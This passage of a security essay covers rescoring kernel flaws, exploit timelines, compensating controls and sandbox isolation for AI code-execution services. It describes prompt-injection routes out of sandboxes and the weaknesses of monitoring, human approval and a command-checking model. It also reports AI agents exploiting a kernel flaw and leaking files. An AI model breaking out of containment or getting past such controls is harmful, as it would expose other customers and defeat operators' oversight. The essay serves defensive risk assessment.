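KEV does well here partly because vendors' public reports tend to cover the same attacks that CISA lists. Earlier research that Shimizu and Hashimoto cite used a much larger commercial record of attacks. KEV contained only 5.9% of the exploited flaws in that record, while EPSS selected 82.0%. How the instruments rank therefore depends on which record of exploitation the researchers use.

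Even a single scoring system can give different results for the same flaw. A serious bug in Drupal, a system for running websites, emerged in May 2026. scaveza's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026), posted on the forum of the security company Tenable, listed it with a CVSS score of 6.5 (medium). WA SOC's *Drupal SQL Injection Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government, listed a score of 9.8 (critical). A company that acted only on high scores would have treated the bug as urgent or routine depending on which notice it read.

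### When running untrusted code is the purpose

Every customer of a code execution service already has the local access that flaws such as Copy Fail require, and prompt injection may give the same access to people who are not customers.

Security teams often lower the priority of a flaw because no hostile input reaches the vulnerable code. That works when a server runs a fixed set of programs, but in a sandbox an attacker may write the program and can call any part of the kernel that the isolation layer exposes. The security owner should therefore assume that the vulnerable code is reachable unless a test shows that the sandbox blocks access to it.

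CVSS lowers the score of an attack that depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, such as precise timing. High attack complexity can lower a kernel flaw's score from 7.8 to 7.0, for example. But a customer who can start thousands of sessions can keep trying. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success and the attempts were independent, 5,000 attempts would have about a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a setting that defeats one may defeat them all, and failures may crash the machine and alert the operator. Even so, the discount for complexity is too generous for a service that allows unlimited retries.

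Finally, EPSS forecasts attacks observed in the outside world and does not cover an organisation's own agents. Agents at OpenAI used a known kernel flaw on 19 July 2026, and a low EPSS score would not have been evidence against that danger. A laboratory that tests capable models needs to know how likely it is that the flaw will be useful to one of its own models, and no public tool estimates that.

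### Rescoring the kernel flaw

In an invented example, a hosted service runs model-written Python for paying customers, with each session in a container on a shared Linux kernel. A published kernel flaw with a CVSS 3.1 base score of 7.8 lets local code gain root. The fixed kernel does not yet work with the GPU driver, whose vendor promises a compatible release in five weeks.

The security owner uses the environmental metrics to rescore the flaw before counting any compensating controls. The numbers in brackets are the CVSS weights for each value.

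| Metric | Published value | Value for this service | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local (0.55) | Network (0.85) | Any customer can submit code over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) | No change |
| Privileges required | Low (0.62) | Low (0.68) | A customer still needs an account, but CVSS uses a higher weight when scope changes |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) | No change |
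| Scope | Unchanged | Changed | A breakout reaches other customers' containers |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | High (0.56 each) | High (0.56 each) | Root gives full control in both cases |

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* sets out the calculation. The impact sub-score is 1 − (1 − 0.56)³, or 0.915. With unchanged scope, CVSS multiplies this by 6.42 to get an impact of 5.87. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85, or 1.83. Their sum is 7.71, and CVSS always rounds up, so the published score is 7.8.

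For this service, exploitability becomes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85, or 3.11. The environmental formula for changed scope gives an impact of 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 × 0.9731 − 0.02)¹³, or 6.13. CVSS adds the two and multiplies by 1.08 to get 9.98, which rounds up to 10.0 and moves the flaw from high to critical. An analyst who enters the same values as base metrics will get 9.9, because the base formula differs slightly.

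Both changes can be challenged, and either one alone gives a score of only 8.8, which is still high. CVSS counts someone who logs in remotely and runs a command as a local attacker, so a strict scorer could treat a customer who submits code the same way. A flaw changes scope when its effects cross from one security authority to another, and the standard's wording, reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, names a sandbox as one kind of authority. A sceptic could reply that one kernel governs all the containers, so no boundary has been crossed. The critical rating is the better reading for this service because environmental metrics are meant to describe the operator's own situation. Here, anyone with a payment card can submit code, and a successful attack would harm other customers.

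The temporal metrics could lower the result again. CVSS multiplies the score by 0.95 once an official fix exists, which would give 9.5. This operator cannot install the fix for five weeks, so it should not apply this reduction.

The critical rating may require a more senior signatory, and any remediation deadline that the company ties to the score will also move.

### How soon exploits arrive

The Zero Day Clock is a public dashboard that measures the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that the dashboard estimates this time averaged one week in 2025 and one day in 2026, and forecasts one minute for 2027. These figures have spread widely, so the method behind them is worth examining.

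According to a February 2026 description, Zero Day Clock measured the time from a flaw's publication in NVD to the earliest exploit date in several public databases. When the exploit came first, Zero Day Clock counted the gap as zero in the median. Its forecast extends an exponential curve fitted to the yearly medians, so the forecast is reliable only if the decline continues at the same pace.

Jericho found two definitions on the Clock's site in March. One measured the time until confirmed exploitation, and the other measured the time until an exploit became available, which may be much earlier. NVD's date may also come long after the public first learned of a flaw, which makes the gap look shorter or even negative. The Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB counted 89. Jericho also argues that exploitation looks slow in the early years partly because few people recorded it systematically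 then.

Figures for recent years have the opposite problem, because a flaw from 2026 that attackers first use in 2029 cannot yet be counted. StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, concedes this while defending the trend. The Clock also covers only flaws with known exploitation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. It may therefore help estimate how soon an attack would come, but not how likely one is.

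Other counts show no such collapse. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Penligent reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list was 80 days. It contrasts this with a 2025 median of five days from the security company Rapid7, which looked only at new high- and critical-severity flaws that entered CISA's catalogue. The trend depends on which flaws researchers count and which event they use as the endpoint.

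On 20 May 2026, researchers at Miggo, a security company, used Claude to watch for Drupal's patch, work out what it had fixed, and build an exploit. They had a working exploit 51 minutes after detecting the patch, for less than $10 in model fees, according to The Drop Times' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* (2026). Itai Goldman, Miggo's co-founder, estimated in SC Media that a specialist without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

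Miggo sells protection for the period before a patch, and the test covered only one flaw, which Drupal had announced in advance. The researchers also had to help Claude when it got stuck, and they attacked only their own copy of the software. But Drupal (2026) reported that real attackers were already trying to exploit the flaw by 22 May. Linux kernel patches are public too, so an attacker can study them in the same way, although kernel exploits are often harder to make reliable.

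The October flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, left even less time. The security company Calif found the two flaws with AI help on 1 August, and Amazon detected an attempt against a decoy server on 17 October (Mondaq, 2026). The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October, and Amazon reported broad exploitation later that day (Mondaq, 2026). A Symantec analyst cited by Coker said the first reported attempts came 19 minutes after disclosure.

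PHP was an unusually attractive target because an attacker needed no account and could try millions of websites. Most kernel flaws do not give attackers these advantages. Still, the early attempt on the decoy shows the risk of waiting for news of an exploit, since at least one attacker knew about the flaw before the public did.

The dispute over averages makes little difference for the service in the example, because its operator expects to run the flawed kernel for 35 days, longer than all of these intervals except VulnCheck's median. The security owner should assume that a working exploit will be available to customers for most of that time.

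### How few flaws attackers use

Attackers ignore most published flaws. The 90 exploited flaws that Shimizu and Hashimoto found were 0.3% of their sample. The security company Qualys found that 357 of 48,172 flaws from 2025 (0.74%) were both remotely exploitable and in active use by attackers. Its security chief, Nathan Smolenski, gave these figures in Help Net Security's *Qualys CISO on what security teams can do as exploit campaigns grow*. Recorded Future (2026) lists 57 flaws that attackers were using in June 2026.

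Exploit code is much more common than actual exploitation. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) tracked 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026 and found exploits for 4,015 of them, or 19%. Many of these exploits will never be used in an attack.

The low figures describe flaws in general, so they are a weak reason to accept the kernel flaw without much worry. Qualys counted only flaws that an attacker can use remotely, which would leave out a kernel flaw that needs local access, however dangerous it is in a sandbox. All such counts also omit attacks that nobody detected or reported. Attackers choose flaws that give them something valuable, and a reliable route from a container to root is far more useful to them than a typical bug, particularly on a machine that holds other customers' data.

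Because the rate is low, if a scanner reports 200 flaws on the host, the security owner can reasonably leave most of them to the normal schedule and concentrate on those that weaken the sandbox, expose credentials or open a path out. General-purpose rules may not identify those flaws. Shimizu and Hashimoto's rule would leave the kernel flaw in the example to the normal schedule if it were absent from KEV and had an EPSS score below 0.088.

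### Flaws that combine

Scoring systems usually rate one flaw at a time, but an attacker can use several in sequence. Smolenski describes how a flaw that needs local access seems manageable until another flaw provides that access. Coker reports Symantec's warning that frontier models can combine low-severity flaws in ways that people would not find.

CVSS can score a simple chain of flaws. Suppose a medium flaw, scored 6.3, lets an outsider run code with few privileges on an internal machine if an employee opens a file. The machine also has a local kernel flaw scored 7.8. An analyst who combines the easier entry of the first with the full impact of the second gets 8.8, higher than either score alone, so a team that looked only at the two original scores would underestimate the chain's severity.

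An attack chain that includes a loosened control, such as a kernel flaw combined with open egress, is harder to spot because the loosened control has no score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that earlier studies compared scoring systems in the abstract, without examining how their disagreements affect a model of an attack spreading through a particular network. Operators therefore have little research to guide them in judging such chains.

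A practical method is to list what each open flaw or loosened control requires and what it gives an attacker. For example, a kernel flaw might require the ability to run code and give root on the host, where a stored credential requires root and gives access to another service. Whenever one entry gives what another requires, the security owner should assess the two together, even if different people accepted the risks. The list will not include flaws that nobody has found yet, so a short chain that ends in serious harm deserves attention even when no known weakness provides one of its steps.

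### Recording uncertainty

A single score in the record doesn't show how much of it rests on judgement. For the kernel flaw, the security owner could write that the published score is 7.8 and the adjusted score is 10.0, or 8.8 if a reviewer rejects one of the two changes. The record should include every metric value so that someone else can repeat the calculation. Koscinski and colleagues advise against averaging results from different systems, which would hide any disagreement between them, so the record should list EPSS, KEV and SSVC results on separate lines. Each result needs a date, and the EPSS result also needs its version number.

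The record is also more useful if it separates what the team observed from what it assumed. "We found no public exploit on 3 March after checking these four sources" is better evidence than "No known exploit", which may mean only that nobody looked. If the team assumes that the sandbox blocks the vulnerable part of the kernel, it should record that assumption and name the person who will test it.

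When an attempt to exploit a flaw fails, the record should state which exploit the team tried, on which kernel and for how long. It should describe the failure as weak evidence that the flaw is not exploitable, unless the team can explain why the attack cannot work. *The Death of Patch-First* (Vuijsje and Cohen, 2026), an account of the Drupal experiment, reports five failed attempts before the exploit worked. A defender who had stopped after the fifth could have concluded that the flaw was not exploitable.

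When the evidence supports a wide range of likelihoods, the security owner should give the risk owner both ends of the range. In the example, the security owner might write that a breakout within five weeks is plausible, that the team cannot put a reliable percentage on it, and that a public exploit for this kernel version would make it likely. This would help the risk owner decide more sensibly than an EPSS percentage that leaves out the service's own customers and agents.

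## How mitigations are weighed

The critical score for the kernel flaw in the invented example did not account for any compensating controls. The risk owner also needs to know how much such controls reduce the risk, because by signing, the owner accepts whatever risk remains. Controls are easy to overrate, since a setting can look correct in a configuration file and still do nothing against the flaw.

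### Five tests for a compensating control

A compensating control deserves credit in a risk acceptance if it meets five conditions. It must address the accepted risk, already be in force, have held up when tested against the flaw, work independently of the failing component, and have someone monitoring it. The response to Copy Fail in spring 2026 shows how easily a control can fall short.

Besides giving an attacker root, Copy Fail could let a program in one container temporarily change file contents that other containers on the same machine were reading (Docker, 2026). Daytona, which hosts sandboxes, tested this on its own machines and found that one customer's sandbox could affect what another customer's sandbox read (*Security Update*, 2026). It did not observe an escape to the host. A control that only prevented such escapes would therefore have left customers exposed to one another.

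A planned control does not count as a mitigation until it is running. Daytona was already moving its machines to a newer kernel when a security flaw became public, but the machines it had not yet moved were still vulnerable. Within 12 hours, Daytona had patched those machines or disabled the vulnerable component on them.

The usual way of disabling the component did not work everywhere. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), the company's version of Linux has the component built into the kernel, so administrators have to change a startup setting instead. An operator that copied the usual workaround without testing it could have recorded a control that had no effect. Docker's first mitigation broke networking for many 32-bit programs, and its second gives full protection only on hosts with one of two additional Linux security systems switched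 on.

The most convincing test of a mitigation is to run the actual exploit in a laboratory. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) describes a weekend of such testing in the container setup that the GNOME software project uses for its build machines, where the kernel blocked the attempt to gain root. A hosted service would also have to test whether one customer can affect another, as Daytona did.

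Operators of code execution environments are most likely to overlook the test of whether a mitigation is independent of the flaw it is meant to contain. A firewall on the host can block a container's traffic, but the host's kernel enforces the firewall's rules. An attacker who gains root through a flaw in that kernel can switch off the rules and stop any monitoring program that runs on the host. Both controls work well against ordinary misbehaviour, but they deserve almost no credit against this flaw.

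Finally, controls can stop working by accident. On some Linux systems, Docker's protection works only if administrators start Docker with a particular option. A later restart without that option removes the protection, so someone has to be responsible for noticing when this happens.

### The payment-card standard's version

Companies that handle card payments follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), which has one of the few detailed written tests for compensating controls. Its criteria, reproduced on the unofficial website WithPCI, overlap with most of the five tests.

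| Test for a sandbox control | Nearest rule in PCI DSS |
|---|---|
| It addresses this risk | The control meets the intent of the original requirement and gives a similar level of defence |
| It is in force now | The control cannot make up for a requirement that the company missed in the past |
| Someone has tested it against the flaw | The company documents how it validated the control |
| It does not depend on the failing component | No direct equivalent |
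| Someone watches it | The company is responsible for maintaining the control |

PCI DSS also requires a compensating control to go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. Compass IT Compliance's *PCI DSS Compensating Controls* explains that a company cannot claim credit for a control that the standard already requires for the same item. The rule prevents double counting and would suit sandboxes. If an operator's policy already required closed egress before the kernel flaw appeared, closed egress does not compensate for the flaw.

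A company needs a legitimate technical or business constraint before it can use a compensating control. In *All About INFI*, a presentation for the PCI Security Standards Council, O'Connor and Bloomfield rule out poor planning and the wish to please customers as valid constraints. An incompatible GPU driver would probably qualify, but reluctance to drain busy machines probably would not. The Council also requires independent assessment, so its *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing any control they helped to design or install.

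A compensating control cannot make up for a missed requirement after the fact. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a compensating control be used* gives the example of a company that did not install a critical patch within 30 days of its release. An operator under the council's standard that ranks a flaw as critical and expects to patch it 35 days after the release would therefore need its control in place before day 30.

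PCI DSS holds compensating controls to a stricter standard than a risk acceptance needs, because a control that passes replaces the original requirement. In a risk acceptance, a weaker control can still count as partial mitigation because the risk owner accepts the remaining risk.

### Stronger isolation and separate machines

NVIDIA's red team divides its controls for coding agents into mandatory and recommended ones. The mandatory controls block network access to arbitrary sites, file changes outside the agent's working folder, and all changes to the agent's configuration files, which can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. The recommended controls include giving the sandbox a separate kernel, keeping secrets away from the agent, and regularly clearing out old sandboxes. This ranking makes sense on a developer's laptop, where the main danger is prompt injection and the machine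 has one user. On a hosted service, strangers share the machine, so a separate kernel should also be mandatory.

Two large cloud companies already consider containers inadequate as a security boundary. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* advise customers not to rely on them for this purpose because breakouts are "very common". AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), a notice about three container flaws, states that AWS does not use containers to separate customers from each other.

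The kernel flaws of 2026 support their advice. Google reported that its gVisor-based sandbox was unaffected by Copy Fail, and later by Dirty Frag and Fragnesia. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, made the same claim for E2B's microVMs. Google and E2B sell these products, but the claims are plausible because both sandboxes direct a program's system calls to a kernel separate from the host's.

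Stronger isolation still leaves the software around the sandbox exposed. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *GKE* security feed reported flaws in the program that prepares containers for launch. The gVisor sandbox could not protect the host from the worst of them because the vulnerable steps happened before it started. An attacker needed permission to create containers on the cluster, which a customer who only submits Python would not normally have.

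MicroVMs have also had flaws. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with root inside a Firecracker microVM could crash the software that runs it and, under further conditions, might be able to run code on the host. Only users who had turned on an optional feature were at risk, and no AWS service was affected. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, a companion program that serves as Firecracker's second line of defence. These flaws justify keeping other controls behind the microVM, but they are a weak argument for staying with shared containers, where a single kernel flaw may be enough to let an attacker escape to the host.

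An operator can also give every customer a separate physical machine. A program that breaks out can then reach only its own customer's work, and the separation largely removes the danger from hardware side channels between customers. This is expensive when customers use a machine for only a few minutes a day. It also doesn't protect a customer whose session an attacker has taken over through prompt injection, and the machine still has to communicate with the operator's central systems. If the operator reassigns the machine without wiping it, the next customer may find what the previous customer left on it.

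### Closed egress and short-lived credentials

Closing egress makes it much harder for an attacker to send stolen data out or control a compromised sandbox remotely. It protects well against prompt injection, where the attacker usually has no other way to collect the data. It protects less well against a malicious customer, because the service returns each program's output to the person who submitted it, so a customer who breaks out of the sandbox and reads someone else's files can print them. Closed egress also does not prevent damage inside the environment.

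Most environments need some exceptions to a block on outbound traffic, such as the package proxy that became a route out of OpenAI's cluster. NVIDIA recommends limiting even website name lookups to trusted servers, since an attacker can hide data in them. After files leaked from Cowork through an approved address, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own access token. The sandbox can still reach Anthropic's API but can no longer use an attacker's account there.

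Anthropic found that standard components such as gVisor and its virtual machine software held up, but the filtering proxy it wrote itself failed. An operator that writes a new proxy in a week to mitigate a kernel flaw should therefore treat the proxy as another risk until someone outside the team has tested it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key remains useful. If a key lasts 15 minutes instead of 24 hours, it will probably have expired by the time an attacker finds it in an old log. But an attacker already inside can use it immediately and may be able to request another when it expires. A program can copy a lot of data in 15 minutes, so what a credential permits usually matters more than how long it lasts. The credentials on each Daytona machine, for example, could manage only the sandboxes assigned to that machine and could not read their contents. Daytona still replaced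 all of them after Copy Fail, although it had found no sign of an attack.

### Monitoring and shutdown

Monitoring reduces harm only if a person or automatic system responds before the harm is complete. For example, an attacker could copy one gigabyte of customer files over a connection of 100 megabits per second in 80 seconds. If an alert appears after two minutes and an engineer needs another 15 to stop the machine, the monitoring records the theft but does not prevent any of it. The same monitoring would be very useful against an attacker who needed several hours to find a way into other systems.

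A security owner can test this by comparing how long the attack would take to do serious harm with how long the team took to stop a simulated attack in its last exercise. A team that has never run such an exercise has no basis for the second figure.

*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, criticises the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy. The taxonomy is a public project that scores sandboxes on seven layers of defence. Its monitoring score depends on whether logs exist and how hard they are to alter, but not on how quickly a warning reaches a person. The taxonomy also has no score for what happens after containment fails.

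Some attacks leave little for monitoring to detect. Anthropic notes that when hidden instructions cause an agent to send data through an authorised service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Inspecting the material before the agent reads it gives the operator a better chance of catching the attack, but adds some delay.

Coder's chief executive argues for automatic shutdown because people cannot respond fast enough, and would let safety officers take further steps manually. But a false alarm cuts off paying customers, so operators have a reason to set the trigger too high. A shutdown also cannot bring back data that has already left the machine. It should cut the machine's network connection or power from outside, because an attacker with root access can make the machine ignore a command to stop.

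An operator can also shut down part of the service. Daytona paused new sign-ups until it had dealt with every vulnerable machine, which prevented attackers who heard about the vulnerability from opening accounts to exploit it. Existing customers, including any hostile ones, kept their access. This was a sensible compromise for a few hours, but over five weeks it would become costly and give less protection, because attackers could look for existing accounts to take over.

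### Human approval

Anthropic found that its users approved 93% of requests. Most of these requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not show that users approved many harmful actions. Their fading attention is more worrying, because this approval fatigue means that frequent use can weaken a control. NVIDIA warns of the same problem.

Experience changes how people supervise agents but does not remove the problem. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They watched for signs that it had gone wrong instead of checking each step. This approach requires an attentive user who understands what the agent is doing, and it becomes harder when several agents work at once.

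Human approval gives almost no protection against a kernel flaw. The reviewer would have to recognise an exploit in a program that may be hundreds of lines long, and hosted services usually run code with no reviewer. NVIDIA also notes that an application cannot see or control what a program does after it has started another program, so approving the first command can mean approving actions the user never saw.

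Approval works better for rare decisions with a clear consequence, such as whether an agent may contact a new outside address. NVIDIA wants a new approval each time an agent breaks an isolation rule, and considers it inadequate to approve an action once and allow it from then on. Some actions should be blocked even with approval. NVIDIA includes changes to an agent's configuration among these, because a tired user could otherwise approve removing every other control.

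Anthropic has partly replaced human approval with a model that checks each command. The model wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of agent actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it as an additional layer inside a sandbox. If the model were the only barrier between customers, missing roughly one in six of these actions would be far too many.

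### How much several layers add up to

Operators often justify accepting a risk by listing several imperfect controls, all of which an attacker would have to defeat. This justification is weaker if the controls can fail for the same reason.

If three layers each fail against one attack in ten, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

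Now suppose that each layer fails in 10% of attacks, and that 5% of those failures have a shared cause that defeats all three layers at once. The shared cause occurs in 0.05 × 0.1 of attacks, or 0.5%. Each layer also fails independently in 9.5% of attacks, and all three of these failures coincide in 0.095³ of attacks, or about 0.086%. The total is about 0.59%, or one in 170, which is almost six times the rate if all failures were independent.

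A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the chance of every layer failing only to about one in 197, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Keeping three layers but cutting the shared failures from 5% to 1% would reduce it to about one in 510. Spending money on separating existing controls may therefore achieve more than spending it on another control.

In a container service, the overlap can be far larger than 5%. The container, the host's firewall and the monitoring program may all depend on the same kernel. If so, the three layers amount to roughly one against a flaw that gives an attacker root on that kernel. Less obvious shared causes of failure include an administrator password that gives access to every control and a single team that has to respond to every alarm.

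Generic ratings of mitigations can fail to account for which component is flawed. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy gives a strength of 3 out of 4 to limits that the kernel enforces, and only 2 to software that an operator could reconfigure. That ranking is reasonable in general, but a filter on a separate machine may be the stronger control when the flaw is in the kernel. The taxonomy gives its top score to designs that keep the protected resource out of the sandbox. A credential that never enters the sandbox would qualify, and a kernel flaw inside the sandbox does not expose it.

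The calculation also assumes that layers fail at random, but an attacker can study them, choose the weakest and try again. The result is best used to compare arrangements of controls. It should not appear in a risk acceptance as the probability of a breach.

### Mitigation before repair, or instead of it

Itai Goldman of Miggo argues in SC Media that security teams should distinguish systems that are "unpatched and exposed" from those that are "unpatched and mitigated". He compares two companies that each take four days to install a patch. One blocks the attack route within four hours, while the other leaves it open until the patch is installed. Their patching times are identical, but the second company is exposed for about 24 times as long. Goldman would measure the time until a team reduces the risk as well as the time until it installs the fix. He would start the clock at the first credible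 warning, before any exploit is public, and stop it when a team has either installed the patch safely or confirmed that an interim control blocks the attack.

Copy Fail supports the case for mitigating first. The researchers published a working exploit on 29 April, and Red Hat released its first fix on 4 May. Docker reported on 27 May that Ubuntu, another common version of Linux, still had no kernel fix. For almost a month, an operator on Ubuntu had no vendor patch to install, but it could mitigate the flaw, move its workloads or stop the service.

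The opposing worry is that once a team has blocked the known attack, the patch will seem less urgent and the engineers will move on to other work. Both Goldman and The Hacker News' *Patches Take Weeks, Here's What to Do Until Then* (2026) say that mitigation should not replace the patch. However, Miggo sells interim protection and the Hacker News article promotes a guide to it, so there is little incentive in either case to discuss how often the patch never follows. The article also claims that most mitigations are never tested, but gives no figure.

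US government guidance differs on whether a mitigation can replace a patch. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, CISA's answers to common questions treat installing the available patch as the default. FedRAMP, however, tells cloud providers that they may mitigate a flaw until attackers can no longer automate its exploitation or reach it from the internet, and that CISA's order then does not require full remediation. A provider could read this as permission to leave the flaw in place, which would be especially risky in a code execution environment because customers' programs reach the kernel however well the operator guards its public website.

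Operators should mitigate first, but a mitigation should change only the recorded risk level, and the flaw should stay listed as open. Mitigations also tend to become less effective over time, as configurations change and attackers find variants that the original test did not cover. Docker describes its mitigation as a way to reduce exposure and calls a kernel update "the correct fix".

### Controls for the kernel flaw

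In the invented example, the operator can immediately install the fixed kernel on every machine without a GPU, so those machines no longer need a risk acceptance. The operator then moves each GPU customer from a shared container host into a separate virtual machine that controls its own GPU. The incompatible driver now runs inside the virtual machine, so the operator can install the fixed kernel on the host.

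The kernel inside each virtual machine still has the flaw. *Mitigating Copy Fail CVE-2026-31431*, a discussion on the Qubes OS forum, describes a similar problem, in which a workaround on the main system has no effect on the kernels inside its virtual machines. The security owner should therefore assume that a GPU customer can gain root and judge the remaining controls by what that customer could do next.

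The operator blocks outbound traffic from the GPU machines and includes common Python libraries in the starting image, so sessions need no package server. The host can enforce the network rules because root access inside a virtual machine does not give control of the host. The same firewall would have failed the independence test when customers shared the host's kernel. The operator also shortens the life of storage credentials from 12 hours to 15 minutes and limits each one to a single customer's files.

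Before counting these controls as reducing the risk, the security owner runs an exploit for the flaw in a test virtual machine that holds no customer data. The team then tries to reach a second virtual machine, an outside address and another customer's storage from that machine. Any GPU customer still in a shared container is exposed to the unpatched flaw, so the operator suspends that customer's sessions until the move is complete.

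Even with the mitigations, a malicious program can probably take control of one customer's virtual machine until the new driver arrives. A hostile customer gains little from controlling their own machine. But if an attacker hijacks an innocent customer's session through prompt injection, the customer could lose any work in the machine, and the attacker could use its storage credential until it expires. Harming other customers would require a further weakness in the virtual machine software, the GPU or a shared service. The Firecracker flaw of April 2026 was such a weakness, and exploiting it required root access inside the virtual machine, which this kernel flaw provides.

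The argument for counting a change of scope in the CVSS calculation is now much weaker, and without a scope change the flaw scores 8.8, which is high but not critical. The more senior signatory should still make the decision, because the lower score is correct only while the virtual machines keep customers apart.

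## When looser isolation can be justified

An operator that has loosened its own sandbox, unlike one waiting for a patch, could often tighten it the same day, though this would stop the work that needed the extra access. Some of that work is worth the risk, but whoever wants the looser setting should have to justify it.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for loosening a control rests on five premises:

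1. The work needs the access.
2. No stricter design would serve.
3. The remaining controls contain the likely failures.
4. The possible harm is proportionate to the benefit.
5. The permission is narrow and temporary.

The conclusion follows only if all five are true. Access that the work doesn't need is unjustified even if the result is valuable, and temporary access can still cause serious harm before it expires. Some of this overlaps with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary guidance for companies that train and test "super intelligence", the US government's current name for the most advanced AI. The agencies advise these companies to give agents only the access their tasks need, to limit network access to a strict list of destinations where possible, and to route it through a monitored gateway.

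Engineers tend to ask for the access they are used to, so their claim that the work needs it is weak evidence. A job that fails without the internet may need only a single file from it. The team can check most such claims by running the job with access closed, logging what it tries to reach, and opening only that. This does not work when nobody can predict what an agent will need to reach, such as when it has to research an unfamiliar problem. The team should then state in the request that the job needs open-ended exploration, which makes containment much more important.

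The second premise has to account for the time and money a stricter design would take. Otherwise, a sceptic could object that it rules out all looser isolation, since a stricter design always exists for anyone with enough of both. A team requesting looser isolation should therefore list the alternatives it considered and what each would take to build. The team could reasonably skip a package mirror that takes a week to set up if the job lasts two days, but not if the access will stay open all year. It is also hard to justify rejecting a stricter design that the organisation already uses elsewhere.

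Containment is the premise most likely to fail, because nobody can list the likely failures of a capable agent. The US agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The best answer is to limit the consequences of an agent's actions without trying to predict its methods. If a gateway refuses every address outside a short list, the operator does not need to foresee why an agent might attack a stranger's server. A monitor gives less assurance because it has to recognise bad behaviour. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the frontier-model evaluation non-profit METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The agencies caution against relying on those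 systems alone.

Harm and benefit are difficult to weigh when they fall on different people. A laboratory that tests a dangerous model learns something useful, but an outsider may lose a database. The risk owner can look up the worst plausible harm to outsiders in the record and consider whether those outsiders would think the benefit justified it. They might accept the risk to find out before release whether a model can attack companies on its own, since those companies gain from the answer, but they would not accept it to save an engineer two hours. Honest risk owners could still disagree about many cases in between.

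Finally, temporary permissions often outlive their purpose. The operator can prevent this by setting an end time on the firewall rule, so that access ends unless somebody renews it. Narrow permissions create a different problem, because a team that needs a separate one for every job will file dozens of requests and stop reading them. Standard approvals for common requests solve much of this problem, provided that each has been fully justified once.

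### Packages, GPUs, containers and coding agents

A sandbox that installs packages rarely needs access to the public site that hosts them. An internal mirror that only serves downloads is stricter and sufficient, so a request for open internet access is not justified. Public registries also accept uploads, so an agent that can reach one may be able to publish there. The mirror still needs its own assessment, as OpenAI's experience with one showed.

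The need for looser isolation is easy to establish for GPU work because the program has to communicate with the driver, so the operator must open an otherwise closed path to the host's kernel. Whether a stricter design would meet the need depends on who shares the machine. If one team runs its own code on its own data, a container with access to the driver is usually reasonable, because the team would bear most of the harm. If strangers share the host, a virtual machine with its own GPU is the better design. Customers who need only a fraction of a GPU may find that too expensive, in which case the request should include the price difference so the risk owner can judge whether the savings justify the exposure.

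Agents that write software sometimes have to package it as a container and run it. The quick way is to give the agent's container special privileges or let it control the host's container service, but either is close to giving the agent root on the host. Accepting that risk will rarely be justified, because some tools can build containers without root, and a microVM confines the agent's root access to the virtual machine. With a microVM, an operator can safely loosen one layer of isolation because another is strong.

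A developer who runs a coding agent on a laptop may want to switch off its permission prompts, which protect less than they appear to because of approval fatigue. But without them, there may be nothing to stop the agent from reaching the employer's keys. An operating-system sandbox removes most of the interruptions and still restricts the agent, so the second premise does not hold for switching off the prompts without a sandbox.

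The same setting is much easier to defend in a disposable virtual machine that holds a copy of one code repository, has no stored keys, and can contact only the model. The worst outcome is probably a few hours of lost work, or a bad change that a reviewer has to catch. The developer has to keep the machine that way, though. Copying a personal access token into it so that the agent can submit its own code brings back much of the laptop's risk.

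### The Anthropic and Irregular incidents

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do, usually before its release. To measure hacking skill, testers often set a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They also switch off the classifiers that block misuse in the released product. The sandbox then has to contain a capable model that has been told to attack.

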